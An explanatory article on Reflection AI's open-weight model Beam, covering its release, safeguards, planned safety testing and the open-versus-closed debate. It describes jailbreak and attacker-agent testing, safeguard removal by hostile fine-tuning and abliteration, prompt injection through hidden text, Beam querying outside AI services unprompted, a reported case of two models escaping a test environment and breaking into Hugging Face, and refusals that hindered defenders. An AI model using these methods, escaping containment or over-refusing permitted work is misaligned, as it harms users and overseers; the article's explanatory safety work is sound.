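# Safety testing and oversight of Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam

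## What Beam is and what releasing its weights means

Beam is a large language model, a program trained on text to write prose and computer code. The New York startup Reflection AI released it in October 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The chipmaker Nvidia has funded Reflection, which presents itself as a Western alternative to the Chinese companies that make most of the strongest open-weight models.

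The day before Reflection announced Beam, Olson (2026) wrote in the Axios report *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* that the open models being built to compete with China's "can be harder to monitor and regulate" than closed models from the leading American companies. Olson added that supporters see security advantages in the wide availability and transparency of such models. The two sides disagree about whether safeguards still work after a model is downloaded, whether outside access makes a model safer, how much risk one more open model adds, and what governments can still do after a release. These disagreements all depend on what a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights.

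### Reflection and the release

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection in March 2024 after working as researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Laskin is chief executive and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer, according to the Fortune article *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 and worked on AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Both men later helped train Google's Gemini models.

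When Reflection emerged publicly in March 2025, it planned to build an autonomous coding system. The announcement by Lightspeed, one of its investors, did not mention openness, according to the newsletter Turing Post (2026). By October 2025, when it raised $2 billion, Reflection was promising "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". There are two accounts of why it changed, and both may well be true. The Information reported in July 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had urged the new plan on one of the founders at a meeting in August 2025, and that Nvidia backed it with an initial $800 million. Antonoglou gave Turing Post a technical reason. Reflection specialises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. That works only on a strong base model, and Antonoglou thought the West had no open one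 that was good enough.

*Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Reflection's intended customers as Western companies and governments that do not want to use Chinese models or are not allowed to. Olson mentions banks and the Pentagon. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the US national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy research programme. In Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), Laskin argued for openness by comparing science on a closed model to rocket science in which "you only get to look at the rocket" and never take the engine apart. Reflection had not released a model of its own by then, though investors valued it at $25 billion.

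Axios broke the news of Beam's upcoming release on Sunday, October 4. A Reflection spokesperson declined to comment, but Olson's sources said the company had spent recent weeks explaining its plans to interested parties in Washington and elsewhere. On October 5, Reflection previewed Beam and opened a waitlist for a select group to try an early version. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* that the model was still in final red-teaming and evaluations and that the weights were due later in the month. Meta released a larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15. Reflection put Beam's weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, on October 16.

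### The model

Beam has 501 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers that help determine how the model turns its input into output. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the output. Beam is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that many of its parameters sit in separate blocks, and a small routing component picks a few blocks to use for each token (a word or piece of a word). Beam therefore uses only about 23 billion parameters at a time, and each token takes roughly as much computation as it would in a 23-billion-parameter model.

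The saving does not extend to memory, because any block may be needed for the next token. A machine running Beam therefore normally has to keep all 501 billion parameters at hand. At two bytes each, they take up about a terabyte, well beyond an ordinary laptop. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Reflection also published compressed versions, which store each number in less space with some loss of quality. The people who run Beam in full will mostly be those who own or rent servers, which is hard for a casual user but fairly easy for a company or a well-funded criminal group.

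Beam handles only text. Its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, is a million tokens, enough for several long novels or a large body of code. Reflection built it for coding and for "agentic" work, in which a model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next over many steps. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of data, then trained it with reinforcement learning for four weeks, during which it made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the intended buyers as businesses and developers who want to pay less than they do for competing models.

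### Open, closed and open-source

A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). A ChatGPT user, for example, sends a question to OpenAI's servers and gets an answer back, but never has a copy of the model. Users of an open-weight model can have their own copy, so a bank could run Beam in its own data centre without sending customer records to anyone.

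Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still close its own service but not services run by others. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI held the only copy of its Kimi K3 model, so it could turn users away. It had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained that Moonshot's plan to publish the weights later that month would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves.

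News stories, including Deutscher's and Capelouto and Gold's, often call Beam "open-source". In the stricter sense, an open-source model comes with what outsiders need to study how it was made and rebuild it, including the training data and code. Ai2, a research institute, releases its OLMo models this way. Reflection released Beam's weights and tools for running and customising it, but withheld the complete pretraining data and the training pipeline, as Turing Post notes. Outside researchers can therefore test how Beam behaves and examine its inner workings, but cannot search the full training data for, say, material on dangerous chemistry.

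Beam is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model for any purpose. Its conditions mostly concern keeping copyright notices and marking changes. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open are stricter. Marshall (2026) reports in the VentureBeat article *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that products built on Meta's model must display its name, and that companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to it as a service.

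### Changing a model, and testing it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A startup that sells a coding assistant might fine-tune Beam on thousands of worked examples in the programming language its customers use. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it is much of the reason companies want weights. Reflection published "recipes" for fine-tuning, which are code templates that developers can adapt, and tools that measure how a customisation changes the model's abilities and safety guardrails. Measuring the guardrails matters because fine-tuning can weaken them, by accident or on purpose.

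A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. Some safeguards are part of the weights. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent. But a model that refuses too readily is no use to a chemist or security engineer with an honest question. Microsoft AI (2026) called balancing safety and helpfulness a key technical challenge in building its model MAI-Thinking-1.

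Other safeguards sit outside the model. One is a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. A company might use one to block any answer that contains working malware. Some filters are also language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is given a written policy along with the content and checks whether the content breaks the policy. Account bans are another safeguard outside the model.

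Before release, developers look for faults in two ways. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model behave harmfully. For example, a tester whose request for malware is refused might ask for it again as part of a scene in a thriller. An evaluation is a repeatable test, such as giving two versions of a model the same 500 harmful requests and counting how many each refuses. Evaluations also measure abilities, which developers cannot infer from a model's training tasks alone. Reflection reported that Beam got better at browsing the web during training although its training tasks included no browsing, and that once it had web access, it learned without instruction to query other AI models.

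### One request, two routes

Suppose someone wants working code to break into a hospital's network through a flaw that the hospital has not yet patched.

On a closed service this person first needs an account, which usually gives the developer an email address, a network address and often a payment card. The request then goes to the developer's servers, where a filter can block it or flag it for staff before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, because its training included requests of this kind. If the model writes the code anyway, another filter can catch the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also keep records, unless it has promised a customer not to. If the same person later calls the request a classroom exercise, and an hour after that a film script, staff can see the pattern and close the account. Once staff know which wording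 worked, they can adjust the filters or retrain the model, and the correction applies to every user.

All of these controls can fail. People open new accounts under false names, and a filter that stops crude requests may miss carefully worded ones. But the developer has several chances to stop misuse, and a failure at one control leaves evidence that the developer can use at the next.

Suppose the same person downloads Beam instead. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the count doesn't show what any copy is for. The person loads the model onto a rented server and types the request, and nothing goes to Reflection. No filter checks the request unless the person has installed one, which someone with this aim has no reason to do. The only remaining safeguard is any refusal training in the weights, and Beam may well refuse. The person can then try a hundred other wordings, or run a script that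 tries ten thousand overnight, with no account for Reflection to ban. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. If any of this produces the code, Reflection may learn of it only if the hospital is attacked and investigators work out which model wrote it.

The company that rents out the server could cut the customer off, but it usually can't see what the customer types into a model running there. The hospital's own defences are also still an obstacle. But Reflection's last chance to intervene was when it decided what to publish.

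People can use Beam through Reflection's own hosted version, through another company's service, or by downloading the weights. Reflection's version is free during a public beta, and Reflection can apply every control to it that a closed service has. Outside companies such as Baseten also host Beam and sell access to it, and each decides whether to filter requests or ban customers. Anyone who dislikes the rules on one service can switch to another or download the weights.

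### Why the tests come first

The developer of a closed model can keep monitoring it after launch and correct problems it missed beforehand. Releasing the weights removes most of that ability, as companies that favour open release accept. Reflection, Nvidia, Meta and many others signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 that argues against banning open weights. The letter acknowledges that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse".

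In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab, another American company that publishes weights, makes safety testing a necessary part of its release process and calls it "an imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model could do in dangerous domains. The tests also have to cover uses that the developer does not intend. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model only for sorting content and advises against offering it to the public as a chatbot. OpenAI still tested it as a chatbot because it could not prevent people from using an open model that way.

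The eleven days between Beam's preview and its release were the last time a bad test result could change what the public received. If a tester had found a serious fault on October 15, Reflection could have retrained the model or delayed the release. After October 16, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who preferred the faulty version could keep using it.

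## What Reflection said and published about testing Beam

Reflection has described in some detail how it plans to test its models, but Beam's results on those tests are much harder to find. On October 5 the company promised to publish Beam's safety results along with the weights, and it later wrote that it had published a safety report. That statement appears in *Member of Technical Staff*, an undated advertisement for safety researchers, which names an "Open Safety Framework" and a "Beam Safety Technical Report".

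A search in early December 2026 found neither document, and no model card for Beam (a developer's description of a model's training, uses, limits and test results). The safety report may well contain figures that appear nowhere else, so the absence of such figures from news coverage and job advertisements is no evidence that Reflection skipped a test.

### The October 5 announcement

When Reflection previewed Beam, it said it was conducting final red-teaming and evaluations, which implies earlier rounds. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the company planned to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights, and to open-source the safety tests it had built for its own use.

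Reflection had already published capability results for Beam. The model scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, just behind the 81.0 of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection also claimed that Beam reasons about as well as GLM-5.2 with three to four times less computation, and it published the formula behind that claim. The formula multiplies twice the number of active parameters by the average number of tokens the model generates. Publishing it allowed Pogorelec to point out what it leaves out, such as the computation a model spends on reading the prompt. Reflection had not yet published its safety results, so outsiders could not check Beam's safety in the same way.

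Running safety tests last makes sense because any further training can change how a model behaves, so results from an earlier version may not hold for the released one. But Reflection had already told the public to expect the weights that month, which gave it an incentive to interpret borderline results generously or postpone slow tests until after the launch. There is no evidence that it did either.

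### Eleven days of early access

Between the preview and the release, selected people from the waitlist could try an early version of Beam. The weights were not yet public, so these users presumably ran the model on servers Reflection controlled. Reflection could then have recorded what they asked and what Beam did, if its terms allowed.

Early users are good at finding everyday faults that a company's own testers can miss because their tests cover only what they thought of. Beam might refuse to tell a security engineer how a well-known piece of malware spreads, which would show Reflection that the model was too cautious. Or it might delete a file that a user needed when asked to tidy a project folder.

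A small group is less likely to find rare faults. If Beam did something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the early users had 3,000 conversations in total, there would be about a 26% chance that any of them encountered the fault. At 100,000 conversations a day, the same fault would occur about ten times a day.

People who join a waitlist for a coding model also mostly want to write code, so they have little reason to spend the week trying to get a nerve-agent recipe out of it. Without the weights, they could not have tried to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which anyone could try from October 16. Reflection would have needed testers whose job was to attempt both kinds of attack.

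At least one outside organisation tested Beam before the release. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, posted on October 5 that Reflection had given it access. Its early results suggested that Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence, meaning it needs few tokens to finish a task. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026) reproduces the post, which covers ability and efficiency but not safety.

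### The second model

The Next Web's coverage of the preview mentioned a second model under its heading on safety. According to Pogorelec, Reflection trained this separate "safety and alignment" model from the same starting checkpoint as Beam, then combined the two through distillation. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, and Reflection had several to choose from. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* that the company first trained Beam Base on text and code. It then used "midtraining" to extend the model's context window and improve its reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. The midtrained version seems the most likely shared starting point, because it comes just before Beam's intensive practice at coding and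 agent tasks.

From there, one copy went through the reinforcement learning, while the other learned safe behaviour, which presumably included when to refuse. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model. When there are two teachers, one common method is to give the student many requests and have it imitate whichever teacher suits each one. For example, the student imitates the coding model when asked to fix a bug and the safety model when asked for a nerve-agent recipe. With enough examples, one set of weights can learn both coding and safe behaviour.

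Reflection probably had a practical reason for using two models. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewards a model for completing them, while safety training teaches it to refuse some requests. When engineers train one model for both at once, progress on one goal can set back the other. With two models, a safety team can work on refusals without disrupting the coding run, and each team can see whether its own training is working.

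Reflection merged the second model into Beam rather than running it separately to check Beam's answers, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can do for other models. A company that downloads Beam gets only the safety behavior that carried over in the merge, and anyone who fine-tunes Beam can overwrite that behavior.

A student model imitates its teachers imperfectly, so a good score for the safety model would not automatically carry over to Beam. Some requests also involve both teachers' areas, such as one to fix a bug in a program that turns out to be ransomware. Reflection therefore needed to test the merged model, and ideally every version of it that the public would get, since compression, for instance, can affect a model's refusals as well as the quality of its answers. In its undated advertisement, Reflection asks safety staff to verify that safeguards still work in compressed versions, and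 to check Beam with web search on and with custom system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

In January 2026, nine months before Beam came out, Reflection advertised for a safety lead. Reflection wrote in the advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), that this person would run its red-teaming and act as a "critical gatekeeper", checking that every release "meets the lab's risk thresholds before it ships".

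A risk threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which a developer holds a model back or adds safeguards. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that makes people with no training in biology much better at growing a dangerous virus. Setting the level early makes it harder to explain away a bad result just before launch. Reflection's thresholds are presumably in its Open Safety Framework (OSF), because the undated advertisement describes staff using tests of dangerous abilities to "inform OSF risk determinations and launch decisions".

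Reflection wanted a gatekeeper willing to make "high-stakes decisions regarding model release", which suggests the role has real power. But it is unclear from the two advertisements whether Laskin, as chief executive, could overrule a decision to hold a model back.

In May 2026 Reflection was also looking for a manager to coordinate model evaluations and safety. Reflection AI's *Research Program Manager* (2026) says these managers work inside the research teams and get decisions made when the way forward is unclear. These advertisements show that Reflection was planning for safety work well before Beam's release, but not when it filled the jobs. A safety lead would have had most of a year to prepare for Beam if they started in February, but a few weeks if they started in September.

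The undated job advertisement is the most detailed of the three. Reflection must have written the present text after the preview, because the text refers to the safety report on Beam as already published. Most of the advertisement lists duties for future employees, which may be work Reflection already does or work it hopes to start. Asking for someone to run biology tests therefore doesn't show that anyone ran them on Beam.

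A few passages describe things that already exist, including a set of tests called Iris Safety Evaluations. Reflection wants to expand these tests across more than 15 categories of harm, including self-harm, child safety, fraud and privacy. The tests are to cover single questions, longer conversations and agent tasks. A model that does well in one setting can do badly in another. For example, it might refuse a blunt request for a phishing email but write one after five friendly messages about staff security training. It might also refuse to explain how to steal a password, then steal one as the twelfth step of an agent task.

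Reflection also wants its staff to measure over-refusal, or how often the model refuses harmless requests, on real traffic. This is a check on the other scores, because a model that refused everything would pass every test of harmful compliance.

According to the advertisement, staff work with outside evaluators and government AI safety institutes (Britain's AI Security Institute is one) on testing before release. Reflection doesn't name any institute in the advertisement or say that one tested Beam. Olson's sources said the company spent weeks explaining its plans in Washington, but that doesn't show that officials tested the model. It is not known whether any government tested Beam before October 16.

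### Results for particular dangers

The search found no test scores for Beam on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, jailbreaks, agent misbehaviour or hostile fine-tuning. Reflection's advertisements show how it plans to approach each risk, and there is a little other evidence on cyberattack and agent misbehaviour.

For chemical and biological misuse, Reflection's plans include both capability evaluations and human uplift studies. A capability evaluation might give the model questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the answers. An uplift study tests that directly. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and set both the same task. The uplift is the difference in their success rates.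 If 30 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the model has made a large difference, but a gap of 12 to 10 could easily be chance.

Some uplift studies use written plans. Reflection also mentions wet-lab studies, in which people do physical laboratory work, normally with a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. These matter because someone can describe a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out. Recruiting volunteers and running such a study takes a long time, so Reflection could hardly have done it all in the eleven days after the preview. It may have run one earlier on an unfinished version of Beam, or it may not have run one yet.

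Beam's Terminal-Bench score is indirect evidence of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Breaking into a network largely involves typing commands, reading the output and choosing the next step, and Terminal-Bench measures this kind of skill. But a model can be good at using a command line and poor at finding security flaws, so the score can't replace a test of hacking. Reflection lists cyberattack among the "systemic risks" it wants staff to evaluate, along with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

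A later product suggests that Reflection thinks some hacking tools should not be open to everyone. By late November 2026 it had launched Laser, which carries out penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* reports that Laser can run these tests autonomously and that Reflection limits it to vetted security teams for defensive use. Beam's weights have no such limit. If Laser runs on Beam, the vetting protects only the software and instructions that Reflection built around the model, and a skilled attacker could try to build a substitute. In its advertisement, Reflection also talks of giving vetted teams "more capable models over time", so it may be considering restricted access for some models as well as tools.

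A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, like the malware request written as a scene in a thriller. The simplest test is to give the model a fixed list of known jailbreaks and count how many work. Reflection wants its staff to go further and build "attacker agents", AI programs that read each refusal, change their approach and try again.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the requests on a fixed list. If each new attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. One model may refuse every version of a request, while another may comply with any version of a single trick, and an attacker that adapts is better at finding out which. For Beam, the success rate after hundreds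 of attempts would be more informative than the rate after one, because a person running a private copy has no account that can be closed and can keep trying.

The evidence on agent misbehaviour includes that Beam, without being taught to, queried other AI models and online services that extract text from documents. Pogorelec calls this useful in an agent, but also "behavior worth logging before you give Beam network access". If a bank's private copy of Beam pasted a customer's record into another company's chatbot for help, the bank would lose the privacy it wanted. Reflection's account, as Pogorelec and Constantin report it, doesn't include how often Beam did this.

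Reflection also wants to test for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. A web page might contain a line of white text on a white background telling the agent to email its files to a stranger. Simple refusal tests don't catch this, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

The advertisement also mentions a live trial in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. Reflection writes that Beam "runs a real business" in this trial. Over weeks of trading, an agent may make mistakes that nobody thought to test for, such as giving a discount to every customer who asks for one. The advertisement includes no results from the trial, which may have begun only after the release.

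The last danger is that someone deliberately removes Beam's safeguards. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples of complying with harmful requests. Another, called abliteration, requires no further training. The attacker compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. Reflection's advertisement lists resistance to both methods as a research problem, among those that "matter most for open weights", rather than as a check that a model must pass before release. The company therefore seems to regard tamper resistance as unsolved, though its framework may still require a test. OpenAI ran hostile fine-tuning tests on its gpt-oss models before release. A similar test of Beam would show what a determined attacker could get out of the weights, which the unmodified model's refusal rate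 cannot show.

### The tools released with the weights

Reflection's fine-tuning recipes come with measuring tools, Deutscher reported, which give users a way to check for accidental damage. Users can run the same tests before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a bank fine-tunes Beam on its customer-service chats, then gives both versions 200 requests for help with fraud. If the original refuses 190 of them and the bank's version refuses 140, the fine-tuning has weakened a safeguard. The bank can add examples of refusals to its data, train again and repeat the test. Without such tools, its developers might check only whether the new assistant answers customers well.

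The tools are most useful to people who want to keep the safeguards. Someone trying to remove them can run the same tests to check whether the removal worked, and a careless company can skip the tests altogether.

It is also unclear whether the tools include the internal safety tests that Reflection promised on October 5 to open-source. If Reflection published them, outsiders could run them on the released weights and compare the results with the company's. But a developer could also train a model on the published questions, which could raise its score without making it safer on other requests.

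Reflection wants to supply filters as well. In its advertisement, it asks staff to build classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, for hosting companies and the open-source community to install. Some would be linear probes, which score the model's internal activity with a simple formula instead of reading its text. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers it uses. Deutscher's account of the release covers fine-tuning recipes, settings for popular hosting software and a small "drafter" model that speeds Beam up, but not filters. Unless Reflection supplied some separately, companies that hosted Beam in its first days had to find their own.

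## The case for concern and the case for openness

In the October 4 Axios article, Olson covered the safety dispute in only two sentences, writing that open models "can be harder to monitor and regulate" than the leading closed ones and that supporters see security advantages in open models' availability and transparency.

Olson did not name anyone who holds either view, and Reflection's spokesperson declined to comment. The article came out a day before Reflection announced Beam's size, test scores and plans for safety results. The two sentences are therefore about open models in general and are not evidence about Beam.

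The case for concern and the case for openness could both be right. Reflection can't see what a bank does with a private copy of Beam, but the bank's security team might still find Beam very useful for fixing the bank's software. Monitoring is also a separate problem from regulation, since a banking regulator can demand bank records that Reflection never sees.

Both views had already appeared in a 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. The benefits NTIA listed included taking some market control away from a few large developers and letting people use AI without sharing their data. The risks included deliberate misuse, failures of oversight and unclear accountability.

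*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2026 the lag was only a few months, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

### The case for concern

The main worries about open-weight models appear in the title of Lauren Fichten's October 1 report for CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Fichten also cites researchers who say China's embrace of open weights is closing its gap with the United States in AI capability. That makes the worries more pressing, because a more capable model can do more harm when safeguards are missing.

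The argument for concern has four premises. The first is that a developer can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, points out that oversight of open models depends on users being transparent, and that malicious users won't be. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, writes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that people who generate images of child sexual abuse prefer open models because they can use them offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation.

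The owner of a machine running an open model may not know what the model is being used for. A January 2026 Reuters story by Vicens, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reported that thousands of servers were running open models outside the security controls of the large AI platforms. The researchers warned that criminals could easily take over these servers and use the models for spam, phishing or disinformation. An investigator who traced the messages back to a server might then find only its owner, who would also be a victim.

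The second premise is that people can remove an open model's safeguards. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to remove them, many easy to find by searching for "uncensored". Safeguards on closed models fail too, so the premise is a comparison between open and closed models. The AI researcher Yoav Artzi accepts that a model's refusals are not foolproof but, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares open weights to a pistol left out on a table and closed ones to a pistol locked away.

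Third, nobody can undo a release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request. xAI and Google can patch the versions on their servers, but Reflection can't patch copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

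The fourth premise is that holding any single company to a rule does not settle the matter. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. After Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an open model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why one company's caution may achieve little. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall similarly argues that the spread of Chinese open models highlights the limits of safeguards that developers control.

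Licences don't solve this problem. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence for an earlier open model prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used the model for Chinese military purposes. Beam's Apache licence doesn't include such a prohibition.

These premises support strict limits only for a model that can do serious harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent industry sceptic of powerful open models, accepts this. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who misuse them. He would instead require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

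Anthropic has since applied the argument to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report in late September arguing that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Reflection compares Beam with the previous version, GLM-5.2, but no public test shows whether Beam is good enough at hacking for the argument to apply.

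### The case for openness

Supporters of open models have five main arguments, and only the first two are about making AI safer.

One argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed. In a mission statement quoted by Forlini, Reflection calls open systems "safer" because more researchers can find vulnerabilities and improve safeguards. Laskin makes a similar argument by comparing closed models to a rocket that scientists may look at but never take apart. With Beam's weights, a university team can study the model's internal activity as it refuses a request, repeat a test thousands of times, and publish the results without asking Reflection for access.

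The July open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Reflection signed, compares open-weight models to open-source software, where public code can be more secure than secret code because more people check it. The comparison has a weakness, because a criminal who prefers an unsafe version of Beam has every reason to reject a fix, unlike someone whose web browser has a security hole.

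In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay argues that publishing weights doesn't go far enough and calls for truly open-source models. On this view, Beam is only partly open to inspection, since Reflection did not release the full pretraining data.

The second argument is that defenders need strong models they can run and adapt themselves. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, wrote in July that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that want governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

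Supporters often mention an incident from that month in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run itself. Supporters believe the incident shows that closed models can cause harm and that their safeguards can hinder defenders.

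Z.ai makes the same argument for its own models. It said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai calls this an "open shield".

Amodei disputes the general claim that open access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Amodei's example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The Hugging Face incident can't settle the general question because it concerns computer security, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw the day it is found.

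People also disagree about computer security. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that this claim is overstated.

The third argument is that users of open models keep control of their data. The ATOM Project, a 2025 campaign for American open models, wants people to be able to build and modify AI without sending their data to a few closed providers. Its supporters include Delangue and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, as well as a research director at Nvidia. The signatories of the July open letter add that customers with their own copy can't be locked into one supplier. For example, a hedge fund that has fine-tuned Beam on its trading records could keep using that version if Reflection raised its prices or closed down.

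Fourth, supporters say open models stop a few companies from gaining too much power. Reflection AI wants to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, and says on its website that openness will keep that technology's power from being "captured by a few". It presents openness as a continuation of the values behind the internet and the open-source operating system Linux. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models.

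This argument also has a practical version. If most hospitals relied on the same closed model, a fault or a break-in at one company could affect them all. The open letter's signatories call such models "single points of failure". But open weights spread the use of AI more widely than the ability to create it, because few organisations can afford the chips. The ATOM Project estimates that a leading open model requires a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and The Next Web reports that Reflection used 10,500 for Beam's reinforcement learning.

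The last argument is that Western users shouldn't have to rely on Chinese models. The ATOM Project reports that some American organisations have been slow to adopt Chinese models because they worry about censored answers, insecure code and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger can set off). It also warns that American researchers are becoming dependent on China. By its count, versions of Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models added to Hugging Face each month in 2025. That November, it listed Reflection among the American developers it was watching most closely, though Reflection had not yet released a model.

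This last argument supports choosing Beam over a Chinese open model, but not over a closed American one unless a bank also wants lower costs or control of its data. It also depends on Chinese models remaining available whatever American companies do, and whether they will is central to judging how much risk Beam adds.

### Commercial interests

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives could reduce what it can charge. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from almost any model that people want to run. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) describes another motive for Nvidia, which is that a few dominant AI companies could design their own chips and reduce its profits. Lambert writes as a supporter, since he wants more American open models and regards Huang's departure as a major setback.

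But a company's business doesn't always predict its position. OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, and both signed the July open letter. Amodei's testing requirement would apply to Anthropic's own models too. Commercial interests are a good reason to check each company's factual claims against other evidence, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

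Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reject the choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They propose that a developer first test how dangerous a model is, then use the results to determine how much access people get. They describe three kinds of access and a possible fourth outcome.

Most models could still be open to everyone. A more powerful model that exceeds a set safety threshold, but would clearly benefit science, could go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. This would follow the example of the UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to medical data on condition that they protect it. A developer could also offer a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will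 be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

They want government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology to help set the thresholds. One tool is a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about safety to the evidence for it. For Beam, the claim might be that the model gives beginners no significant help in making a dangerous virus, even after hostile fine-tuning. Reflection would then need an uplift study using a version of Beam whose safeguards testers had tried to remove. If the study failed to support the claim, Beam would go into a more restricted tier.

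Beam's waitlist preview and later public release look a little like two of these tiers, but it is not known whether test results determined when Reflection moved from one to the other.

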